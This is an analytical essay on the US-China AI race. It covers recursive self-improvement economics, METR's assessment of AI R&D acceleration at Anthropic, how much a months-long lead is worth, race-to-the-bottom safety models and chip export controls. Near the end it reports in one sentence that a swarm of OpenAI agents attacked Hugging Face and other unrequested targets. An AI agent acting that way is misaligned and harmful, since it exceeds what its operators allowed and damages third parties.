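Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that helps only in large runs may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small test. A lab that can run only small tests might discard it.

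### A model of the feedback

Economists often describe research with an equation of this form:

dA/dt = c · Q^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of the methods, and c is a constant. Q is the research input, which combines the researchers' work with the compute for their experiments. The exponent λ determines how much faster progress gets with more input, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β determines how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β = 1 and the research input is fixed, the percentage rate of improvement halves each time A doubles.

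The returns parameter is r = λ/β. If research input keeps growing steadily, each doubling of it eventually yields r doublings of efficiency.

AI adds a loop, because better methods produce better models, and better models do more research. Let f be the percentage by which research input rises when methods improve by 1%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition for progress to keep accelerating on its own, which in this notation is

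r · f > 1

The same product determines what happens to a head start. Suppose two countries have equal numbers of researchers and chips, these numbers don't grow, and the countries share nothing with each other. The leader's methods are twice as efficient as the follower's. With β = 1 and r = 1, the equation gives the following.

| r · f | Leader's rate of improvement compared with the follower's | Efficiency gap |
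|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Shrinks |
| 0.5 | 71% | Shrinks |
| 1 | 100% | Holds |
| 1.5 | 141% | Grows |

The lead in months is the same in every row because, with equal inputs, the follower reaches each level of progress a fixed time after the leader. With a strong loop, progress accelerates, so the same number of months covers more and more progress.

Having more chips can lengthen a country's lead in time. If neither country's stock grows, the one with more chips passes through each stage faster, so its lead in months increases. But if both stocks grow fourfold a year, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's chips always has as many as the leader had two years earlier. It stays 24 months behind, with or without automated research, as long as its research staff also lags by two years and it learns nothing from the leader.

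### How strong is the loop?

Nobody has measured f well. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on how much research effort rises with AI capability. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) raised research effort by about 15%. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, AI would have to multiply research effort sevenfold every year. Their rough estimate from the last two years falls short of that, at about 9% a point, or a bit more than threefold a year.

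That estimate leaves out research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure part of it in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing pretraining data and making models resistant to malicious prompts. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, but a fixed coding agent runs the experiments on a single H100 chip for at most 40 hours. This separates taste from programming skill. They also hired 24 human experts to work under the same rules and used their best attempt on each task as the baseline.

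A model that needs 20 GPU-hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

Another of the paper's results is evidence that this is not the start of a runaway loop. The quality of the models' final solutions, regardless of the compute used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. The models' speed at reaching good results has improved much faster than the quality of their best results.

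The AI systems also haven't invented much. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final solutions, and none contained a component new to the research literature. Most combined or tuned known techniques. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so the test doesn't show that people are better at it. But Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that rare changes like the Transformer produce most of the gains. If so, skill at combining known techniques may not keep progress accelerating for long.

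Real research is also messier than these tasks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, the multipliers for the two models they tested roughly halved, but four tasks were too few for the drop to be statistically significant.

They then added their result to Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. Since December 2025, each ECI point has come with about 15% more research per unit of experiment compute. If that held at a frontier lab where AI directed every experiment and no money went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the returns to better researchers. If people still received a third of the research budget, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. The paper calls these figures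 naive extrapolations, which seems right, since they extend results from one chip to clusters of 100,000.

### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The best evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had access to internal data and staff for 11 weeks. The assessment, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

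Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but calls that number very uncertain. People still direct the research and mostly use AI as an assistant. METR's overall estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.3 to 3, which allows for more than statistical error. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the gain, and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow.

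Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

Anthropic's earlier estimate was lower. Its August risk report said AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). METR thought the report's public version understated the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes.

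The speed-up in methods alone may be larger than 1.9-fold. In Ho and colleagues' central estimates, better methods supplied a bit over half of the frontier's yearly gain in capability, and more compute supplied the rest. If the same split applied to Anthropic, and compute's contribution stayed the same while total progress became 1.9 times as fast, methods must have been improving about 2.7 times as fast as before. This figure is rough because the split is uncertain and was estimated for the whole frontier, not for Anthropic.

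Estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers vary even more. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats this as very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a METR note, Kwa (2026) calculates that if the code is as good as before, eight times as much of it implies that researchers are at least twice as productive, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

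Public benchmarks don't clearly show a recent speed-up in AI progress. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, an August 2026 report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), Fist, Khan and colleagues noted that Epoch AI's index showed no recent speed-up, whereas Anthropic's chart did. The index's earlier speed-up, which Epoch AI dates to April 2024, came with reasoning models, long before AI did much of the research.

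GPT-6 Astra's score in September was on the old trend, but that doesn't rule out faster progress since June. If the frontier had been rising twice as fast since then, it would have been only about three points higher, which is within Epoch AI's prediction interval.

METR also saw models that the public hadn't. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's public releases alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. If that's right, Epoch AI's index should start to rise faster within months of those models' release. A brief speedup would be weak evidence, though. In tests on simulated data, Ho and colleagues' method for detecting accelerations usually found a real doubling within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the cases with no acceleration.

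### Does compute hold the loop back?

The AI Futures Project thinks better methods and automated research do make a compute lead grow. In its model, a lab with the same compute but a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best in the field, progresses only 25 times as fast, because the researchers have to wait for chips to test their ideas. The group adds that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour.

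Based on these numbers, if every doubling of the workforce had the same effect, each would speed progress by about 38%. Making methods improve 2.7 times as fast would then take about eight times as much research labour, which is between Kwa's "at least twice" and the staff's 12. So Anthropic's acceleration is compatible with a compute bottleneck as tight as this model's.

The group uses the model to dismiss the idea that China could make up for its lack of chips with talent. It says that the two to four times as much talent China might have would make little difference. But by the same 38% rule, four times the talent would speed up progress about 1.9-fold, as much as the whole speed-up METR found at Anthropic. The group's conclusion therefore depends on its other arguments, such as its doubt that China has more talent.

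Even with unlimited chips, poor coordination might slow a huge automated workforce. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a report by Phil Trammell, who argues that progress may depend on how well millions of virtual researchers can divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results.

A good counterargument is that better researchers need fewer experiments. In TasteVal, the strongest model needed less than half the expert's compute. Some experiments may also become unnecessary if models can predict their results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to do this for 1,173 experiments. The best model closed half the gap between a naive guess's error and the lowest error that random variation allows, and on the current trend models would close 90% of it by October 2030. More thinking can also replace some computing, though the evidence is thin. Making Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer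 between experiments raised its efficiency by 38% but cost 53% more, and the confidence interval included no gain.

METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in methods, compute or data that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But its view changed several times during the assessment, and Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion. Even a limit that allows a 25-fold speed-up would still fit a year of progress into two weeks.

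The need for compute seems to slow the loop without stopping it. Either way, the country with more chips benefits. Automated researchers also run on chips, so a leader with 16 times the compute can run more of them and test more of their ideas. Its automated researchers may also be better. If the TasteVal trend held for frontier research, a lab using models seven months ahead of its rival's would get about five times as much out of each unit of experiment compute.

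### What this does to the lead

Whether these advantages make a lead grow depends on how quickly methods spread. The AI Futures Project argues that methods leak all the time, because companies query each other's models, read each other's papers and hire each other's staff. It also argues that a crackdown strict enough to stop this would drive many researchers away. But McCandlish's redactions show that Anthropic thinks it still has secrets worth protecting.

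The table assumes that the leader has 16 times the follower's compute and that training compute grows fourfold a year in both countries. In the middle column, methods improve 3.25-fold a year, which gives the thirteenfold yearly growth in effective compute used earlier. In the last column, methods improve 2.7 times as fast, or about 24-fold a year. The figures in brackets give the same lead in doublings of effective compute.

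| When new methods reach the follower | Lead at the old pace | Lead at the faster pace |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 13 months (4 doublings) | 7 months (4 doublings) |
| After six months | 16 months (5 doublings) | 11 months (6 doublings) |
| Never | 24 months (7 doublings) | 24 months (13 doublings) |

These figures are for the long run and leave out distillation and methods that help only at large scale. In the bottom row, the follower has to discover everything itself and repeats the leader's path two years later.

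Faster research doesn't lengthen the lead in months in any row of the table. When methods spread at once, it nearly halves the lead, because the follower needs less time to make up for having fewer chips. But when methods spread slowly, each month of delay leaves the follower further behind in progress. Keeping methods secret for six months puts the follower less than one doubling behind at the old pace and more than two behind at the faster one.

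The same applies to the measured lag of Chinese models. At 14 ECI points a year, a seven-month lag is a gap of about 8 points. If the whole frontier advanced at METR's doubled pace and the lag stayed at seven months, the gap would be about 16 points, roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

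## When is a lead of some months worth having?

American models lead Chinese ones by about seven months, and the lead might be closer to 13 if Chinese labs couldn't learn from American models. Whether those extra months matter depends on how AI makes a country powerful.

In Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), the economist Jason Furman compares AI models to cars. If the leading labs are raising the top speed from 300 miles an hour to 500, racing drivers will care, but everyone else can get by with 100. Furman thinks having the very best model matters for cybersecurity and espionage. For the economy as a whole, he expects how people use AI in their jobs to matter more than which country had the best model first.

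People in this debate rely on three accounts of national power. On the threshold account, the first country to reach some capability has exclusive use of it for a period, and the lead is worth having if that period is long enough to gain something lasting. On the gap account, power depends on how much better one country's AI is than its rival's at a given time. On the diffusion account, power comes from how widely a country uses AI, so total compute and adoption matter more than having the best model.

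### A period of exclusive use

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) relies mostly on the threshold account. It argues that if a Chinese lab had built Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese Communist Party would have been first to get a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. In the future Anthropic hopes for, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and China doesn't get models close to the best of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to secure their software, attract allies and set the rules for AI. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. The measures it wants would hold back its Chinese competitors and help American companies sell AI abroad, and its main example is its own product.

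On this account, the expected value of a lead is the chance that it is long enough multiplied by the value of the lasting advantage. To illustrate with an invented range, suppose that turning a capability into a lasting advantage takes between 0 and 24 months, with every length equally likely. A lead of L months is then long enough with probability L/24, so each extra month adds 4.2 percentage points. The present lead, which 80,000 Hours puts at 6.5 months, would have a 27% chance of being long enough, and a 13-month lead would have a 54% chance. Doubling the compute ratio adds a little over three months under the lead formula, which would raise the chance by 13 or 14 points.

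In this illustration, David Sacks is right that every month counts. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that Sacks, who stepped down as the White House's "AI czar" in May 2026, warned in June that America could lose its lead of six to nine months through overregulation. But if an AI disaster would do as much harm as the lasting advantage would do good, skipping a safety test to save a month makes sense only if it adds less than about 4 percentage points to the risk of disaster. If the disaster would be ten times as bad, the limit is about 0.4 points.

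The result depends heavily on the assumption that gaining a lasting advantage takes between 0 and 24 months. If it always took exactly a year, lengthening the lead from seven months to 11 would achieve nothing, while a 13-month lead would always be enough. If it took a few weeks, today's lead would already be ample. Anthropic says that a regime could deploy a new military capability in "weeks, not years". The case for a lead of up to 24 months must therefore rest on slower work, such as repairing software, building alliances or using AI to design better chips.

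### How long was Mythos exclusive?

Mythos Preview is the best real example of a threshold so far. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, but refused to release it to the public. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, organisations including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation received a limited version for defensive work. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in six of ten attempts.

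By mid-May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same attack in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Anthropic's exclusive use therefore lasted only weeks, though the United States still had both models. The first Chinese challenge came in June. Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance* reports that, with extra prompting, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 could match Mythos at finding bugs. But on the 32-step attack, AISI found that GLM-5.2 got no further than an American model about seven months older.

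So the length of the head start depends on which ability counts as the threshold. For finding bugs with a skilled person's help, the head start was less than three months. For matching Mythos across many benchmarks, the trend lines discussed earlier suggest about 11 months. In the illustration, the shorter head start would be long enough less than 13% of the time, and the longer one about 46% of the time.

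What the leader does with the time also matters. Anthropic says that, with access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. In May, in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*, Sacks said he expected Chinese models to have advanced cyber capabilities within about six months and urged Americans to find and patch flaws before then. Patches last after the rival catches up, so a temporary lead can bring a permanent benefit. But much of that benefit goes to everyone who installs the update, including Firefox users in China, so the head start is valuable without being much of a national advantage.

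Meanwhile, the best American models kept improving. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that those two models broke into a much better defended simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. A Chinese model that matches Mythos in 2027 will therefore be well behind the best American models at breaking into networks. It could still do a lot of damage to a hospital or a small company that hasn't improved its defences, because a weak network takes no more skill to break into when the best models improve.

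### Being better than the rival

Furman thinks the claim that America can't slow down because of China is partly sincere and partly a "convenient rationalization". The sincere part rests on the gap account, since he says that what matters in cyber and military contests is how a system compares with the rival's.

In the random-number contest that matched Jones's results for Hex, a side with R times its opponent's compute wins R/(R + 1) of the time. If effective compute grows thirteenfold a year, a lead of 6.5 months gives a fourfold advantage in compute, which would win that contest 80% of the time.

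| Lead | Ratio of effective compute | Contests won | Added by one more month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 5 points |
| 6.5 months | 4 | 80% | 3 points |
| 13 months | 16 | 94% | 1 point |
| 24 months | 169 | 99% | 0.1 points |

Each extra month of lead helps, though the early months help most. A country that already wins 94% of contests gains little from a longer lead, unless a single defeat would be very damaging. A defender who has to stop all of 20 separate attacks would succeed about 1% of the time with a 6.5-month lead, 30% with a 13-month lead and 89% with a 24-month lead. This is the strongest argument for the long lead Anthropic wants, but it assumes that the attacks are independent and that hacking resembles drawing random numbers, which nobody has shown.

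### Putting AI to work

Lennart Heim argues in a 2025 commentary, republished by RAND, that total compute matters even if Chinese and American models become equally good. He compares AI systems to remote employees. The number a country can employ depends on its chips, and with roughly ten times China's compute, the United States could put ten times as many to work on drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research itself. More work brings more growth and innovation, which strengthens the country further. He therefore considers a narrow gap on benchmarks neither permanent nor "strategically decisive".

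Heim's forecast that China would match American models in 2025 was wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The ratio is less certain, because a chart in the same commentary shows the United States with 77% of total compute capacity and China with 12%, which is closer to six to one. Even six times as many AI workers would be a huge advantage if American companies found useful work for all of them.

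Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has long studied that last condition. According to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* argues that lasting power goes to countries that spread new technologies through their economies, regardless of who invented them. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding attributes Britain's industrial rise less to the spectacular growth of cotton textiles than to the slow spread of iron machinery and mechanisation. The United States outdid Japan in the computer age because American companies across the economy adopted computers more effectively.

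On this view, a country needs many people who can do good enough AI engineering. In a June 2026 interview with UBS, Ding gave the example of a developer who can train an open model further on an industry's data and show how it would fit into a company's work. A country also needs ways to spread such skills from top laboratories to a small firm in the Midwest or in rural Qinghai. Ding expects the United States to win this "diffusion marathon" because Chinese businesses lag in cloud computing and digital record-keeping and are less willing to pay for language models. He worries more about American restrictions on foreign students and cuts to higher education than about the next Chinese model.

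Adoption figures don't show clearly which country is ahead. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4% of working-age Chinese. Because China's population is much larger, it still had 150 million users to America's 58 million. Ding's history suggests that the share matters more, since a technology raises productivity by reaching most of the economy. A count of users is also a poor measure of how much they get done. Ding recommends tracking job postings and the number of tokens that companies use, and gives almost no weight to surveys in which 90% of businesses say they use AI.

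On this view, a lead of a few months in the best model matters least. If AI takes ten years to spread through an economy, a head start of 6.5 months is about 5% of that time, and a country could easily lose it through poor training or bad data. Anthropic partly agrees. It ranks model intelligence first among four fronts of the competition, ahead of domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply.

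### What flattening returns do to each

Suppose returns to compute fall enough that the frontier gains 6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of 14. Both countries' effective compute still grows thirteenfold a year, and the leader still has 16 times as much as the follower for every use. The lead remains 13 months, but its value changes only under some accounts of why a lead matters.

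| Source of power | Value of the lead at 14 points a year | Value at 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive use | 54% chance of a lasting advantage | 54%, but at a later date |
| Capability gap on a fixed scale | 15 points | 6.5 points |
| Contests like Hex | 94% of contests won | 94% |
| Number of AI workers | 16 times as many | 16 times as many |

On the threshold account, a flatter scaling curve delays the critical capability but doesn't shorten the period when only the leader has it. If that capability requires halving the reducible loss, effective compute grows enough to do this in 21 months with the exponent of 0.155 used earlier. With half that exponent, it takes 42 months, but the follower still reaches the threshold 13 months after the leader. Compute loses its value only if returns become so poor that nobody reaches the threshold, or if no threshold exists.

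When performance is measured on a fixed scale, a compute advantage is worth less every year, but in contests like Hex it lasts until the weaker side approaches perfect play. An advantage in cybersecurity could similarly fade if defenders eventually removed nearly every flaw in their software.

As models become more alike, the differences between countries depend more on how many AI workers each has and how skilled the people managing them are. In late 2024, when many people thought scaling had stalled, Interconnected similarly argued that denying China advanced training chips would gradually matter less and that competition would move to applications, where Chinese companies might have a small advantage. That follows for the chips used to train the best model, but Heim's argument suggests that the total stock of chips would matter more, because running millions of copies takes a lot of compute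 even when everyone has equally good models.

This also has a limit, as Furman's cars illustrate. If most people can do their jobs with a cheap, older model, fewer of them will need the newest chips or the best American model. The country with more compute then gains only as long as it has more valuable work to use that compute for.

### How far ahead is far enough?

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington this question in late 2026. Several had said that the United States should get further ahead so that it could feel comfortable slowing down. None had a clear answer about how far ahead. Qian concludes from their policies that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better".

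Amodei argues that a longer lead gives democracies more room to slow down safely, because slowing down by more than the lead would let Chinese projects pull ahead. Qian objects that if nobody says when the lead is big enough, "get ahead first" can become a permanent argument against slowing down.

The threshold account at least allows an answer. In the illustration, a 24-month lead is always enough, and a 25th month is worth nothing. Someone who wants a lead of a given length should therefore be able to say what the country would do with it and how long that would take. Anthropic gives a number but doesn't explain how long each of the things it hopes for would take, and Sacks doesn't give a stopping point.

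Qian also describes how people keep making the argument despite evidence that American models are ahead. They point to other Chinese strengths, such as talent, electricity, data or the use of AI in factories, and treat each as a sign that China is about to win. Some of these strengths do little for frontier AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry consumes almost two thirds of it, and power can't replace missing chips. As for talent, of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

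I think Qian is right that this makes the race argument hard to answer, though the strengths aren't all irrelevant.

On the diffusion account, China's use of AI in factories is an important strength. But delaying a new American model by a few months would hardly change how well Chinese factories use AI, so that strength is a poor reason to rush the development of frontier models.

Many of the people who say that every month counts also have money at stake. 80,000 Hours cites a New York Times finding that Sacks held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while shaping AI policy, though Sacks says ethics officials approved the arrangement. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the defence contractor Palantir and the data company Scale AI won large Pentagon contracts while promoting the idea of a race. These financial interests are a reason to ask for an estimate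 of how much a month's lead is worth, though they don't make the argument wrong.

### Close contests and large prizes

A lead can also be worth having because it leaves time for safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the classic model of this, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

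A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much worse it is to lose to a rival than to win. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then get about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) for letting the leader win. Cutting safety isn't worthwhile as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to

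s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e. The leader takes more risk when its rival is closer and less when the prize is smaller.

To express Δ in months, suppose for illustration that dropping every precaution would save a team a year. A lead of 6.5 months then corresponds to Δ = 0.54. The table gives the resulting risk of disaster.

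| Lead | Risk if e = 1 | Risk if e = 0.5 | Risk if e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6.5 months | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| 3.25 months | 73% | 46% | 0% |

These risks are far too neat to be forecasts, but they show why convergence could make the race either safer or more dangerous. If the lead halves from 6.5 months to 3.25, the risk stays at 46% if the prize also halves, but rises to 73% if it doesn't. Flattening returns may make the race safer by reducing the prize without shortening the lead in months. Distillation makes the race more dangerous because it shortens the lead without reducing the prize for reaching a threshold first.

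Governments act on what they believe a lead is worth, so if they remain convinced that the first powerful AI will decide everything, they will keep taking risks even after the actual advantage of a lead has become small.

The same model supports two opposing policies. Anthropic wants to increase Δ because it warns that a close race would push companies to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing e by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. Reducing e also helps the contestants. The 2021 paper *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* restates the model and gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. The formula implies that for two teams with capabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1, reducing e from 1 to 0.5 raises the average payoff from 0.17 to 0.44, as the average risk of disaster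 falls from 67% to 42%.

The model has only one race, one winner and one decision about safety, so it fits the threshold account much better than the other two. Furman and Anthropic both say the real competition has no finish line. The model also implies that teams take fewer risks when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities. With the same two teams and e = 1, the risk is 50% if nobody knows and 67% if everybody does. Secrecy can have the opposite effect when rivals have agreed to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm's progress becomes visible only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm that breaks the agreement build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, so cheating becomes more tempting.

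*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants' choices depended on their position in the race and their opponents' earlier actions. Unsafe development persisted even when it carried a substantial private risk. The finding comes from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, so it is only suggestive for states, but it implies that a longer American lead might make American labs more careful and Chinese labs less so.

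The follower could also attack, which the model doesn't allow. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from mid-2025, argues that the idea of a decisive advantage is itself dangerous. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to such an advantage, it might strike their data centres or move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips. Neither government would want to discuss safety limits while it feared losing everything. Anthropic instead expects that an overwhelming American lead would deter aggression and make China more willing to cooperate.

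Both effects are plausible, and they probably dominate at different times. A lead that is already overwhelming may deter an attack, but a lead that is still growing gives the follower a reason to act before it is too late. In the illustration, lengthening the lead from 6.5 months to 13 doubles both the leader's chance of a lasting advantage and the follower's chance of being permanently behind. The follower's increased risk has to count against the value of the extra months.

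## What follows for export controls and for slowing down?

The United States can try to lengthen its lead by keeping advanced chips from China, or it can give up part of that lead by making its own companies go more slowly. Many people who make the race argument support the first policy and oppose the second. Both policies act largely through compute, so the lead formula can give a rough estimate of how many months each would add to or subtract from the lead.

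### What denying chips buys

Anthropic warns that without tighter controls the two countries could be about even by 2028. Policy can change the compute ratio a lot. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, cites IFP's projections for the compute each country would add in 2026. The American advantage would be 31 to one without exports or smuggling, ten to one if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about two to one if Washington also allowed large sales of recent Nvidia chips. Under the lead formula, with effective compute growing thirteenfold a year, a lasting fall from ten to one to two to one would shorten the lead by seven and a half months.

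A single new control would add less to the American lead. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad, the target of November's rule, supply a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of what it can use to train frontier models. If China lost that whole third, the formula would add just under two months to the lead. The six months in the title probably refer to compute alone. If China's stock of compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as world chip sales do, replacing the lost third would take a little over five months, but Chinese models would keep improving in the meantime through better methods. The rule also doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in Virginia, and ChinaTalk isn't sure that the Commerce Department will enforce it.

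### Can controls keep a capability scarce?

Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on total compute to fail eventually, because cheaper hardware and better methods keep raising what a small budget can achieve. A compute advantage provides a "governance window", a period when only a few large organisations have the strongest models. During this period, regulators have few companies to watch, and trusted developers can work out safety procedures before everyone has similar models. The window also lets a small group accumulate power. Once it closes, governments would need far more monitoring capacity, or would have to regulate something other than compute, such as data or algorithms.

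That argument rested on the shrinking gap in loss. A year later, Fogelson and colleagues, from the same group, showed that the conclusion depends on the measure. They consider two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially, one faster than the other. If a measure has an upper limit, both developers approach it and the gap vanishes. If it has no limit, the gap vanishes only when the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which rises only from 4.1 to 4.7 between 10²⁵ and 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

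The same two models can look equal or very unequal depending on the length of the tasks used to compare them. Suppose an American model completes 40-hour tasks half the time and a Chinese model does the same for 4-hour tasks. If their error rates are constant over the course of a task, they would complete one-hour tasks 98% and 84% of the time. If both models improve until they can complete tasks a hundred times longer half the time, the gap on one-hour tasks shrinks to less than 0.2 percentage points, but the American model can still complete projects ten times as long as the Chinese model can at the same success rate.

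Chip controls can delay but not permanently stop a rival from reaching a fixed threshold, such as a model that can guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. A delay may be enough for supporters of controls if defenders use it to repair their software. Fogelson and colleagues think, however, that controls can sustain a gap in abilities that have no ceiling.

### How many copies a rival can run

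Export controls also reduce how many copies of a model a country can run, and that number falls in proportion to the chips lost rather than logarithmically. A country that loses a third of its chips gets its next model perhaps two months later, but it can also run a third fewer copies of whatever model it has.

In *Ban the H20*, published in March 2025, Somala argued that American export controls should cover inference chips too. The rules at the time focused on training chips and still let China buy Nvidia's H20, which is useful for inference. Reasoning models, agents and automated research all need a lot of inference. China's chips were also scattered across many data centres, which is a handicap for one huge training run but matters much less for running many separate copies of a model.

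Neither paper from Gundlach's group answers this argument. Fogelson and colleagues explicitly leave open what happens to economic returns when one side uses its growing inference budget to do more tasks. If returns to training flatten, the main reason to restrict chips becomes limiting how many copies of a model can be run.

Chip restrictions may take time to affect the wider economy. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Jia Zijian, founder of a Chinese education technology company, says the restrictions have barely affected companies that build AI into their products. Few of them train their own models, and those that do don't need the most powerful chips. This is one founder's view from about a week after the new rule, but it suggests that controls do little for a country mainly worried about Chinese factories and businesses adopting AI faster.

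### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Zhang Yi of the Chinese research firm iiMedia told AFP that the restrictions could be "an accelerator" for domestic chips (via The Straits Times). Alibaba already plans to train more of its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

Alexander thinks China would develop its own chips even if America sold it some, because Beijing has long wanted to stop depending on foreign technology. Events since have supported this. Washington approved Nvidia's H200 for sale to China, and Hindustan Times reports that Beijing has in effect blocked imports to make companies use domestic alternatives. Lack of access to American chips therefore can't be China's only reason for building its own, though Beijing may have learned from years of controls not to rely on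 American supply.

Controls could still increase China's effort. Suppose they halve China's compute but raise its annual growth factor by 20%, for example from 4 to 4.8. China's compute would reach the level it would have had without controls in just under four years, and exceed it afterwards. Someone who expects the next few years to be decisive can therefore accept more acceleration than someone who expects AI to spread over decades.

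For now, Chinese production is far behind. The memory maker CXMT has begun producing HBM3, a type of memory its South Korean rivals first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of the output is usable. The immediate danger is greater for small Chinese labs than for the technology giants. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai make no profit and must keep releasing new models to raise money, while Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have other income and are believed to hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips.

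### Does the lead limit how far America can slow down?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it making models safe. The plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democracies and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

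The essay also says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, a limit Qian discusses in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never shows how a slightly better model would lead to military dominance.

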